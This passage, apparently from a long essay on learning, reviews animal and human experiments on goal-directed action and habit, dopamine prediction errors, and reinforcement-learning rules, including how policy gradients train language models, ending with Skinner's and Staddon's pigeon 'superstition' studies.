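where B is the number of presses per minute, Y is the number of pellets per minute and n is the probability that a press pays. If n is 0.1, a rat that presses 10 times a minute earns one pellet a minute, and one that presses 40 times earns four. For an interval schedule, a common form is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval between pellets and a depends on the details of the experiment. If t is one minute and a is 1, pressing 10 times a minute earns 0.91 pellets and pressing 40 times earns 0.98. Once the rat presses fairly often, extra effort brings almost nothing.

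Dickinson argued in 1985 that animals learn what an action brings by experiencing this correlation between how much they do and how much they get. On a ratio schedule, a rat that speeds up or slows down soon finds that its rate of reward changes, while on an interval schedule the rate changes little. The same idea could explain the effect of overtraining. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so even on a ratio schedule it no longer experiences how its reward varies with its effort. People's judgements are consistent with this idea. In an investment game that Perez and Dickinson describe, players rated a key as a more effective cause of the outcome after ratio training than after interval training, even when the experimenter had matched the outcomes.

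For a long time, this attractive explanation had little direct support. Bouton remarks that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether a loss of correlation creates habits during extended practice. His own results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the explanation. His rats earned food by pressing during a tone but not between tones, and they hardly pressed between tones. The amount they pressed and the food they earned therefore rose and fell together throughout training, yet some of the rats still formed habits.

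Garr, Bushra and colleagues tested the explanation in 2019 by training groups of rats on interval schedules that differed in how closely the rate of reward followed the rate of pressing. If a strong correlation makes an action goal-directed, the groups should have responded differently to devaluation, but the rats behaved in a goal-directed way whatever correlation they had experienced. This is good evidence that an animal does not need a strong correlation to learn what its action brings. Several laboratories have replicated the difference between ratio and interval training, and it still needs an explanation.

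### Changing what the press causes

Devaluation changes whether the rat wants the food. Contingency degradation instead leaves the food as attractive as before and changes whether the rat needs to press for it, usually by giving the rat the same food without a press.

If free food is added to an ordinary schedule, the chance of food with and without a press may depend on how fast the rat presses, so the rat partly determines the contingency that the experimenter meant to set. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, solved this problem by fixing one probability of water for each second in which the rat pressed and another for each second in which it did not.

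Suppose a rat receives a drop of water with probability 0.05 in each second in which it presses, and never in a second in which it doesn't. The contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. A rat that presses in 20 seconds out of every minute receives one drop a minute on average, and it can double this by pressing in 40. The experimenter then raises the probability for seconds without a press to 0.05 as well. A press is followed by water as often as before, but the contingency is now 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and the rat receives an average of three drops a minute however often it presses. If the experimenter instead reversed the original probabilities, so that water came only in seconds without a press, the contingency would be −0.05 and the rat would lose water by pressing.

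Hammond trained 57 rats under various contingencies, starting with a strongly positive one. When he reduced the contingency to zero, the rats pressed much less.

Unlike a devaluation test, however, this procedure keeps delivering the outcome, so reinforcement may still change the rat's behavior, which is what the experimenter wants to rule out. Free water can strengthen competing activities, such as sniffing at the spout, and it makes the rat less thirsty. To control for these effects, an experimenter can train two actions for two different rewards and give only one reward for free. Competing activities and general satisfaction should then affect both actions about equally, so a larger fall in the action that earned the free reward suggests that the rat knows which action earns which reward. But the rat may instead have tired of that particular reward.

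The severed spinal cords in earlier experiments also responded differently after controllable and uncontrollable shocks, although nothing suggests that they represented the difference. Because a change in contingency can affect a learner through several mechanisms, contingency degradation is most informative alongside devaluation, which tests whether the learner uses the outcome's current value.

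### Tasting the food again

A rat that knows what pressing brings may still press for a food it no longer likes because it has not yet discovered the change. Similarly, a person who falls ill after a meal may order the same dish again and realize only at the first mouthful that it now disgusts her.

Balleine and colleagues contrast two accounts of what happens when illness follows a sugary drink. In the first, the drink becomes a signal for illness, and the rat should avoid working for it from then on. In the second, illness leaves a hidden connection that makes the drink taste bad next time, and the rat learns the drink's new value only by tasting it, a process they call incentive learning. In several experiments, rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and became ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test pressed less.

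Robert Rescorla, however, trained rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, and found that after a single illness they did less of the action that had earned the spoiled reward, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the apparatus explained the different results. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach its reward. After the illness, the rats pushed the panel less straight away, but they pressed the lever less only after tasting the reward again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so the reward followed his rats' lever presses and chain pulls more directly.

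The two-action experiment of 2005 tested this. Sixteen rats learned the sequence, and half became ill immediately after their one session with sugar water. When tested the next day, these eight performed the second action, but not the first, less often than the other rats. In another experiment, all the rats became ill, and then half tasted sugar water again while the other half drank plain water. Tasting the sugar water again made rats perform the first action less often but had no further effect on the second.

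The authors propose that the action nearest the reward depends on a Pavlovian process, and the earlier one on a value that the rat learns by consuming the reward. If they are right, a devaluation test can mislead in both directions. An action close to the food may decline even if the rat isn't using a link from the action to its result. An action further away may continue even though the rat knows what it leads to, because the rat is relying on an outdated value.

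The essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a result that seems to contradict this. Rats had learned that a particular object appeared before a squirt of intensely salty water, which they hated. When the experimenters first made the rats short of salt, the rats eagerly approached the object, although they had never tasted the salt while needing it. The two results conflict less if responses to Pavlovian signals depend on value in a different way from instrumental actions, because the object was a signal and the rats had done nothing to earn the salt.

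Incentive learning offers another explanation for the effect of overtraining. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports experiments in which rats learned to press while hungry and were tested when they were not. Moderately trained rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets while full between training and testing. After longer training, the same experience made no difference. A second study attributed this apparent habit to how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, not to how much they had pressed for them. When the experimenters let overtrained rats eat more of the pellets while full, the rats pressed less too. At least in these rats, the link from pressing to pellets had survived long training, but the value of the pellets had become hard to change.

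### What continued pressing can mean

A fall in pressing is strong evidence of foresight when the experiment has a good control for Pavlovian effects and the test delivers no food. It is much harder to draw a conclusion when pressing does not fall, because anything that hides a difference will produce the same result.

The most obvious reason a test can miss goal-directed action is weak devaluation. Many experimenters let a rat eat its fill of the pellets shortly before the test instead of making the rat ill. Suppose that this removes only a fifth of the rat's desire for them. A fully goal-directed rat that used to press 20 times a minute might then press 16 times, and a difference of four presses is easy to miss among ten animals whose rates vary widely. Experimenters do check that the rats eat less of the devalued food, but this measures how much the rats want the food when it is in front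 of them, which work on incentive learning suggests can differ from how much they want it when they are at the lever.

In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) obtained results that the standard account does not predict. They trained rats on an interval schedule that made pellets available about once a minute, then devalued the pellets by letting the rats eat them freely for an hour before the test. Rats that had completed 16 daily sessions pressed less after the devaluation. Rats that had completed 2 or 8 sessions did not, and the 16-session group no longer did after 31 sessions. If insensitivity to devaluation means habit, these results imply that rats begin with a habit, lose it with more training and later acquire it again.

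Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the early insensitivity arose because the rats were still exploring and had not yet formed a settled expectation or a settled habit. They gave the rats a choice between the familiar lever and one that had never produced a reward. After 2 sessions, the rats did not clearly prefer the familiar lever. After 31, they pressed it almost exclusively, and in rapid bursts.

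The results may have a simpler explanation, which is that the rats with less training pressed too little to begin with for devaluation to reduce their pressing noticeably. With the pellets devalued, the rats with 2, 8 and 16 sessions pressed about equally often. When they still wanted the pellets, the rats with 16 sessions pressed much more than the others. The result after 31 sessions is also less firm than it appears. It comes from ten rats that had already taken the test once, and the effect of devaluation, though not statistically significant, was not close to zero. Iguchi and colleagues point out that other laboratories have found sensitivity to devaluation after very little training, and that their strain of rat may learn slowly. Their warning against diagnosing a habit from a devaluation test alone is sound whichever explanation is right.

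A rat may also keep pressing through inattention. It may know that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting, but fail to connect the two while it presses. Inattention is central to Bouton's explanation of habit, and he argues that habit suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. Rats with an established habit can become sensitive to devaluation again after they receive unexpected food or move to a different setting. Under the definition used here, an inattentive rat lacks foresight in the act because it does not use the link between pressing and pellets in choosing to press. But its pressing does not show that it never learned the link or has lost it.

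Experiments on the brain support this. Smith and Graybiel review studies in which researchers disrupted either the infralimbic cortex, at the front of a rat's brain, or part of the striatum, deep inside it. Behaviour that would normally have been insensitive to devaluation became sensitive. Some of the damage may have prevented the habit from forming. But temporarily silencing the infralimbic cortex after training had the same effect, so those rats must still have known what their action brought and what that outcome was now worth, and weak devaluation can't explain the insensitivity in their case.

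With practice, movements also combine into larger units. Smith and Graybiel's group recorded nerve cells in the striatum while rats learned to run a maze for food. At first the cells were active throughout the run. With practice, many became active mainly at its beginning and end, as if the run had become a single unit. An animal might start such a unit because of its outcome, then complete it without considering each step. If a rat pressed a lever in bursts, the presses within a burst would then be insensitive to devaluation, even though the decision to start the burst was sensitive to it. An experimenter who counted only the total number of presses could wrongly conclude that the rat had no foresight. Counting both the bursts and the presses in each one would help to distinguish a rat that lacks foresight from one that uses it only when starting a burst.

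### People who would not form habits

If repetition turns actions into habits in rats, it should presumably do so in people too, but until 2018 only one experiment had shown this. In that experiment, people learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

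de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed to produce the effect in five experiments, two of which repeated the snack study. In one of the others, 74 students learned to avoid mildly unpleasant shocks to their wrists. A white rectangle on the left of a screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless they pressed the left pedal within three-quarters of a second, and the right side worked in the same way. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the students that this wrist was safe, and tested them without delivering any shocks. A habit should have made the well-practised students press the useless pedal more often than the beginners did. It did not, and extra training made no difference in the other four experiments either.

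These failures do not show that people lack habits. Ninety-nine trials in an afternoon is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door. The experimenters had also told the students which pedal prevented which shock and which wrist was now safe, facts that rats have to work out for themselves, and a rule that someone can put into words is easy to revise.

The failures matter more for how psychologists have interpreted scores on such tests. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, often keep responding for an outcome that no longer matters, which researchers had taken as a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that the tests measure only the balance between habits and goal-directed control, so weak goal-directed control could produce the same score. If the scores measured the strength of habits, much more practice should have changed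 them. It did not, so de Wit and colleagues favour the view that these patients have trouble using what they know about outcomes.

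## How does reward change a learner that predicts no outcomes?

Computer scientists have written exact rules for how reward changes behaviour, so anyone can check whether a rule contains a term for the outcome the learner works for. Some learners adjust their tendencies to act directly, some store a value for each action, and some predict what each action will bring. All three can behave identically throughout training and still respond differently when a food reward loses its value.

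### Adjusting a tendency

A policy is the rule by which a system turns a situation into probabilities of actions. A policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of whatever action the learner has just tried, in proportion to the reward:

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The parameters are the numbers that determine the policy. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the logarithm of the action's probability rises as that parameter increases, so a small step along the gradient makes the action more likely. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The baseline is the value the reward is compared with, and it can be zero. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) presented a family of such rules, named REINFORCE, and showed that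 when reward is immediate, they change a network in the direction that increases its expected reward.

Suppose that a simulated rat can either press a lever or wait, and has a preference for each. Its probability of pressing depends on the difference between the two:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^−(press preference − wait preference))

Both preferences start at 0, so the rat presses half the time. The gradient for the chosen action's preference is 1 minus that action's probability, and the gradient for the other preference is minus the other action's probability. With a learning rate of 1, no baseline and a reward of 1, the first rewarded press raises the preference for pressing by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. The difference between them is now 1, which makes the probability of pressing 73 per cent. Because pressing is already likely, a second rewarded press changes each preference by only 0.27,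 in the same directions, and raises the probability to 82 per cent.

This calculation represents the pellet only as the number 1, so the rat's resulting preferences, 0.77 and −0.77, would be the same if the reward had been water or the end of a loud noise.

### Storing a value or predicting an outcome

A second kind of learner stores a value for each action, which researchers call a cached value. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, describe the usual way of updating it, which for a single action followed by a reward comes to

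new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward the learner expected. If pressing starts with a value of 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, one reward raises the value to 0.5 and a second raises it to 0.75. Suppose this learner chooses by the same formula as the first learner, but with twice the difference between its values in place of the difference between preferences. It then presses 73 per cent of the time after one reward and 82 per cent after two.

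Model-based choice works by predicting what each action leads to and valuing the predicted outcomes:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × present worth of the outcome

Suppose the third learner puts the chance that a press brings a pellet at 0.5 after one rewarded press and 0.75 after two, and that a pellet is worth 1 to it. The value of pressing is again 0.5 and then 0.75, so this learner also presses 73 per cent of the time after the first reward and 82 per cent after the second. Watching the three learners train would therefore not be enough to tell them apart.

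Now take the lever away and let all three eat pellets until a pellet is worth nothing to them. When the lever returns, their probabilities of pressing are no longer the same:

| | Policy gradient, no baseline | Cached values | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one rewarded press | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| After two rewarded presses | 82% | 82% | 82% |
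| After devaluation, before another press | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| After one press that brings a worthless pellet | 82% | 68% | 50% |

The model-based learner multiplies 0.75 by 0 and immediately loses its preference for the lever. It still presses half of the time only because the formula makes it choose at random between two worthless options. If pressing took any effort and the learner always chose the better action, it would stop pressing. If illness had made a pellet as bad as it used to be good, with a worth of −1, a learner still using the formula would press only 18 per cent of the time.

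The cached value of 0.75 contains no information about pellets, so a change in their worth cannot alter it. Daw, Niv and Dayan pointed out in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that this holds even if the learner has found out elsewhere that the food is now bad and has given a low value to eating it. The value of pressing stays the same until a press again leads to that food. This is how a habitual rat behaves when it refuses a pellet in its dish but still presses the lever.

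### What a baseline does

After devaluation, the policy-gradient learner continues to press 82 per cent of the time, however many worthless pellets it earns, because a reward of 0 produces no change. It would also keep pressing at that rate if the pellets stopped. Rats eventually stop pressing when the food stops, so this bare version of the rule cannot fully explain their behaviour.

An unrewarded press can change the learner's preferences if the learner subtracts a baseline from each reward. A common baseline is the average reward so far. According to the documentation for GenRL, a software library, a reward above the average raises the preference for the action taken and a reward below it lowers that preference, while the preferences for the other actions move the opposite way. Suppose that the simulated rat, now pressing 82 per cent of the time, begins to subtract the average of its two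 earlier rewards, which is 1. An unrewarded press changes the preference for pressing by 1 × (0 − 1) × 0.18, or −0.18, and the probability of pressing falls to 77 per cent. A rewarded press changes nothing, because the reward equals the average.

However, an unrewarded wait now weakens the preference for waiting and raises the probability of pressing to 96 per cent. The rat waits less often than it presses, but each wait moves the preferences further, so on average the two effects on the preferences cancel. Niekum and Stone give the general result in their lecture slides, *Gradient Bandits*, that a baseline contributes nothing to the expected change. They explain that it helps by reducing the variance of the updates. If every action earned either 10 or 11 points, a learner without a baseline would strongly reinforce whatever it tried and would have to find the better action from small differences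 between large changes. With a baseline of 10.5, the better result strengthens an action and the worse one weakens it.

One can also work out the average change in the simulated rat's preference for pressing, taking into account how often it presses and waits:

learning rate × P(press) × P(wait) × (average reward after pressing − average reward after waiting)

The baseline no longer appears in the expression. If a pellet counts as 1 and no pellet as 0, the term in brackets is the contingency. The learner's behaviour therefore depends on the contingency, as a severed spinal cord's does, even though the learner never calculates or stores it. Each press and each wait changes the preferences separately, and the difference comes from adding up those changes.

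When free food reduces the contingency to zero, the formula gives an average change of zero, so the simulated rat's preference for pressing stays roughly where it was, whereas Hammond's rats pressed much less. If the effort of pressing slightly reduced the value of each press, pressing would be slightly worse than waiting, and the simulated rat would gradually stop too.

### From pressing a lever to writing an answer

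The same rule can train a language model. The model's policy gives each possible next piece of text a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the gradient of the answer's log probability is the sum of the gradients of the pieces' log probabilities. The training software multiplies this sum by the answer's score minus a baseline and uses the result to adjust the parameters. Developers usually also limit how much one update can change the model.

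The simulated rat's two preferences affected only pressing and waiting. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so a score on one problem also changes its answers to others.

A single average over all tasks would be a poor baseline for a language model, because answers to easy problems would nearly always score above it and answers to hard ones below it, however good they were for that problem. The model can instead write several answers to the same problem, with their average score as the baseline. Suppose it writes eight programs, and the two that pass the tests score 1 while the six that fail score 0. The average is 0.25, so the software multiplies the gradients for the successful programs by 0.75 and those for the failures by −0.25. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

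Another solution is to train a separate network, called a critic, to estimate the score the model is likely to get. The critic stores something like a cached value, but the model can write answers without the critic, so developers can discard it after training.

With either baseline, the model does not receive the score. The gradient depends only on the text and the parameters, and the score determines how far and in which direction the software moves the parameters along the gradient. Two identical copies of a model might write the same program for the same task, with one program scoring 1 and the other scoring 0 because of a fault in the testing software. Although the copies have done the same computation up to this point, they will behave differently after the update.

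The rule, however, does not restrict what the trained network can compute. If a network predicts the result of its answer as part of writing it, and such answers score well, the rule will strengthen the prediction along with everything else that made the answer likely. Training of this kind might therefore produce a system that looks ahead.

### Rewards that come late

A reward often arrives after the learner has done several other things. One way to deal with the delay is to keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. At each step, the learner reduces the old trace and adds the newest action:

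new trace = decay × old trace + gradient of the log-probability of the latest action

When a reward arrives, the learner uses the trace in place of the gradient, so recent actions change most. This produces the pattern that Thorndike predicted for boxes whose doors open late. If the trace keeps 80 per cent of its strength each second, the record of turning the button falls to 80 per cent of its original strength after one second, 33 per cent after five, and about one part in 70,000 after fifty.

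The trace records what the learner did, so the learner can connect an action to a later reward without predicting that reward. The isolated nerve cell from the sea slug must have briefly retained something similar, since dopamine changed the cell only when it came just after a burst of activity.

A learner with cached values can also learn to value an action because of the action that follows it. Daw and colleagues use the example of a rat that must press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. Pressing the lever brings no immediate reward, so the rat updates the value of pressing from the value of the next step, entering the tray. If both actions start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first pellet raises the value of entering the tray to 0.5. The value of pressing stays at 0, because the tray was not yet worth anything when the rat pressed. On the second trial, pressing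 leads to a step worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0.25. On the third, entering the tray is worth 0.75, and the value of pressing rises to 0.5. The rat comes to value pressing the lever because of the pellet two steps away, but it stores no connection between the lever and the pellet.

Language models often receive one score for an entire answer, so every part of the answer gets the same credit, as if the trace did not fade. Training then makes a sound step in a proof less likely if the proof later goes wrong, and a needless digression more likely if the proof succeeds. These errors tend to average out over many answers, because a digression that doesn't affect the score will appear in failures as well as successes. Learning is slow, though, because a single score may cover a thousand choices.

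### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond strongly to a reward that an animal did not expect. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) reports that many studies in several species have found the activity expected if these cells signalled reward prediction errors. The signal goes to the striatum, where it changes the strength of connections between nerve cells. In the worked example of cached values, the first pellet produces an error of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. Dopamine responses to a reward likewise shrink as the reward becomes predictable, and Daw and colleagues describe how the responses move to the cue that predicts it.

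This was an appealing account of habit. If the striatum learns cached values from dopamine, and a cached value contains no information about the outcome that produced it, then a habit should persist after that outcome is devalued. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that classic theories of habit and model-free learning also share the idea that people respond based on past rewards, not their current goals.

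### Two controllers in competition

A rat that has both cached values and a model of its surroundings needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of the action's value. They assigned cached values to the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum and the model to a network centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

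The model-based controller searches forward through the possible consequences. It values an action by the situations it may lead to, weighting each by its probability and assuming that the animal will then choose the best action available there:

value(action in this situation) = sum over next situations of P(next situation | this situation, action) × value of the best action there

The search ends at a final situation, such as having the pellet, whose value is its reward.

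In the simulations, the model-based controller's estimates were more certain early in training. One pellet immediately changes its estimate of every action that can lead to the pellet, whereas with cached values, as in the example of the lever and the tray, the information moves back only one step per trial. But Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of a search adds some error. After many trials, the cached value of pressing the lever became the more certain estimate, and the cached system took control of that action. The model-based controller kept control of entering the tray, which is only one step from the pellet.

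When the simulated rat had two actions for two different foods, it had less experience with each action, and the model kept control of both even after long training. These results match the general pattern in real rats, including the difference between training with one lever and with two.

Experiments with brain damage support the idea that there are two controllers. According to studies that Daw and colleagues cite, damage to the dorsolateral striatum or its dopamine supply can keep overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex and connected regions can make even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each controller seems able to take over when the other is disabled.

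The evidence for how the brain chooses between model-based search and cached values is weaker. The switch to cached values depends on how much error searching is assumed to produce, and a lever press followed by a visit to a food tray is a very short search. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern of results, not exact response rates. In their account of incentive learning, they suggest that tasting a devalued food again makes the model-based controller's estimates more certain, which helps it control behavior, rather than teaching the rat the food's new value. If they are right, rats whose cached-value system has been disabled should not need to taste the food again, which is the one risky prediction they make.

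Keramati and colleagues proposed that time matters more than certainty in determining whether an animal searches ahead. On their account, it does so when the expected benefit of knowing an action's exact value is greater than the reward it would lose by stopping to think. A rat that earns an average of one pellet every ten seconds would lose a fifth of a pellet by searching for two seconds. Rats in a maze do often pause at a junction and look from one path to the other, and they do so less with practice. Keramati and colleagues assume for simplicity that a search gives perfect information, but they acknowledge that this may be false in some experiments, such as those in which the rewarded choice keeps changing.

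### Habits without values

Both theories treat a habit as an action with a high stored value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit needs no value at all. In their model, an action becomes stronger in a situation simply because the animal has performed it there. One can write this idea as

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (action − old strength)

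where "action" is 1 for the action that the animal took and 0 for every other. With a learning rate of 0.1, a press takes a strength of 0.5 to 0.55, and it does so whether or not a pellet follows. This is Thorndike's law of exercise. Reward still matters, but indirectly. A goal-directed system chooses the lever because it brings food, the animal therefore presses often, and the frequent pressing creates the habit.

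In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate a learner with a goal-directed system and a habit system. Action A is rewarded half of the time and action B never is, until the rewards are swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better. The habit system begins to favour B only long after the reversal, once the goal-directed system has chosen B consistently for some time.

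The model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to changes in contingency, and the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. It also explains why people and animals tend to repeat their previous choice even when it was not rewarded. A model with cached values can also account for the first two findings, so they do not favour either theory. The stronger evidence comes from the brain, where signals that correspond to model-free and model-based values largely overlap and occur mainly in regions that experimenters have linked to goal-directed behaviour rather than habit. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that both kinds of value belong to the goal-directed system.

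Experiments with people offer some support. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports a computational analysis in which practised action sequences became stronger through repetition alone.

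*Hierarchical Action Control* challenges the idea of value-free habits with an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions. Devaluing an outcome reduced performance of the sequence that had earned it, but not of the individual actions. If the sequences are habits, they are not value-free. A defender of value-free habits could answer that the rats chose each sequence for its outcome and that only the movements within it were habitual. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves less behaviour for value-free habits to explain.

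If Miller and colleagues are right, Thorndike's law of effect may not describe how rats form habits. On their account, a moderately trained rat presses the lever because it expects food, and an overtrained rat presses because it has pressed so often. In neither case has the food directly strengthened a link between lever and press. The overtrained rat, the textbook example of direct strengthening by a consequence, might therefore not be an example of it, though the sea slug's nerve cell still would be.

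### Dopamine for unexpected actions

The strength formula has its own error term, the difference between what the animal did and what it usually does in that situation. Bogacz proposed in 2020 that some dopamine neurons signal this difference, called the action prediction error, and that the signal trains habits. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found such a signal in mice.

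A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a short burst of tones. The reward was on one side if most of the tones were low, and on the other if most were high. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in two parts of the striatum, the ventral striatum at the bottom and the tail at the back. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with a reward and dipped when an expected reward did not come. In the tail, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and reward made little difference.

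A signal for movement alone would do the same, so the researchers tested whether the response depended on how predictable the movement was. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning did not account for the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger response. Giving the mice more or less reward than they expected did not change the response.

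On trials where the sound favoured one side, the researchers then used light to release dopamine in the tail as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. The light did not change the choice in progress, and releasing dopamine when the mouse learned the result did not change later choices. The mice also did not prefer places where they had received the stimulation, which suggests that it was not rewarding.

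In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only this signal could not master the task because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A learner with reward prediction errors succeeded, and one with both signals learned faster. The mice behaved as the combined model predicted. Destroying the tail or its dopamine supply slowed learning. Switching off the tail's output neurons had no significant effect early in training but increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time. However, control passed fully to the model's value-free part only if the researchers assumed that the value-based part gradually lost what it had learned about actions.

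There are two reasons for caution. The researchers excluded eight mice because their recordings showed responses to reward, which they say the tail lacks. They examined the brains of six of these mice to confirm that the recording fibres had missed the tail, and other laboratories have also found no reward responses there, but excluding mice by fibre position alone would have been better. The link to habit is also indirect, because it rests on theory and on what is known about the region rather than on a test of whether the mice's practised choices survived devaluation.

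### Dopamine for cues without value

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, studied whether dopamine also signals errors in predicting events that have no value. They presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, without any food. Later, B came with food and D did not. In a final test, rats with intact brain function looked for food more during A than during C, although neither had ever come with food. The rats must have combined their earlier learning that A leads to B with their later learning that B leads to food.

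The researchers measured dopamine while the rats were learning the first pairs. Each cue produced a burst at first. Over 12 trials, the response to all four cues shrank, as expected when a novelty wears off, but the response to B and D, which the preceding cue predicted, fell faster and further. In a second group, the researchers then reversed the order so that B and D came first, and the responses to B and D returned at once. In a third group, they swapped the second cues, so that A came before D and C before B, and the response also increased. The rats could still expect some cue to follow, so the signal must have depended on which cue followed.

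When B was later paired with food, dopamine at the same recording sites showed the classic reward prediction errors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine there drives learning of only cached values. A cached value does not include the information that A leads to B, but model-based choice depends on such information.

In the final test, dopamine responded about equally to A and C in the normal rats, even though the rats behaved differently towards the two and earlier recordings of dopamine neurons had found more activity for A. Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine release may not exactly follow the firing of the neurons. The experiment only measured dopamine, so the evidence that dopamine causes this kind of learning comes from earlier work in which researchers switched dopamine neurons on and off. The rats learned to predict one cue from another but did not learn what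 their own actions bring about, so they learned only part of foresight.

### Is a habit model-free?

Whether all habits are model-free depends on what "model-free" means. If it means that the brain stores a value for each action and updates it with reward prediction errors, the work of Greenstreet and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that they all are. If it covers any learning that stores action values or action tendencies without predicting which outcome will follow, a habit that grows by repetition is still model-free. Under either definition, the animal doesn't use a representation of the outcome when it acts.

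Dopamine can no longer be treated as a sign of learning without foresight. Costa and colleagues found dopamine error signals during learning that supports inference, and Greenstreet and colleagues found them during learning that seems to involve no value. To know what an animal learns from a dopamine response, we need to know which kind of error the response tracks and which part of the brain receives the dopamine.

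A failed devaluation test also cannot show why an animal keeps pressing. The cause might be a tendency that reward strengthened, a cached value or repetition. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to vary the frequency of an action independently of the amount of reward, as Nebe and colleagues did with people.

When a language model is trained by a policy gradient with a group average as the baseline, an answer that scores no better than the others does not become more probable, however often the model writes it. Learning from repetition is closer to the model's first training, in which it learned to predict text. In that training, the software raises the probability of whatever piece of text came next, without any score, and raises it more strongly the lower the probability the model had given it. Greenstreet and colleagues measured the same form of error in mice, although the mice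 were learning to repeat their own actions rather than to continue what others had written.

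## What is strengthened when reward follows the wrong thing?

Thorndike held that a reward strengthens whatever the animal has just done, even if the reward would have come anyway. A policy gradient has the same weakness, because it contains no term for why a score was good. Animals and models acquire habits that nobody meant to reward, but coincidental reward explains fewer of these habits than psychologists once supposed.

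### Pigeons fed by the clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described what hungry pigeons do when food arrives regardless of their behaviour. He kept the birds at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds.

Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor. Skinner had seen little or none of these movements before the regular feeding began.

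Skinner explained the pigeons' repeated movements by accidental reinforcement. If a bird happens to be turning when the food hopper appears, it turns more often, so it is more likely to be turning the next time the hopper appears. Short intervals between feedings should work best, because a bird that has just eaten is still near the hopper and doing one of a few things, while ten seconds later it could be doing almost anything.

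The simulated rat that learned by policy gradient would largely fit this explanation. If every action earned it a reward of 1, its chance of pressing would be 73 per cent after a first press but 27 per cent after a first wait. Two such rats could spend long periods doing opposite things because they happened to start differently.

Skinner's birds were also persistent. One came to hop from its right foot to its left while food arrived once a minute. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, and it resumed when the food returned. After he extinguished the hop a second time, the bird responded to the food with a different habit, walking about the cage.

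Skinner wrote that the bird behaves as if its movements caused the food to appear. His explanation doesn't require the bird to believe this.

### What the birds were doing when the food came

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behavior in more detail. They fed four pigeons every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. An observer pressed a button for each kind of movement, so the record showed what each bird was doing in every second between meals.

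Once the birds had settled down, their behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after eating, they turned in circles, flapped their wings or stretched their beaks toward the ceiling. These "interim activities" varied from bird to bird, and food rarely followed them directly. Later in the interval, each bird began a "terminal response" that continued until the food arrived. In all but one bird, this was pecking at the wall around the food opening. The exception put its head into the opening during the irregular schedule, but changed to pecking after the switch to regular feeding.

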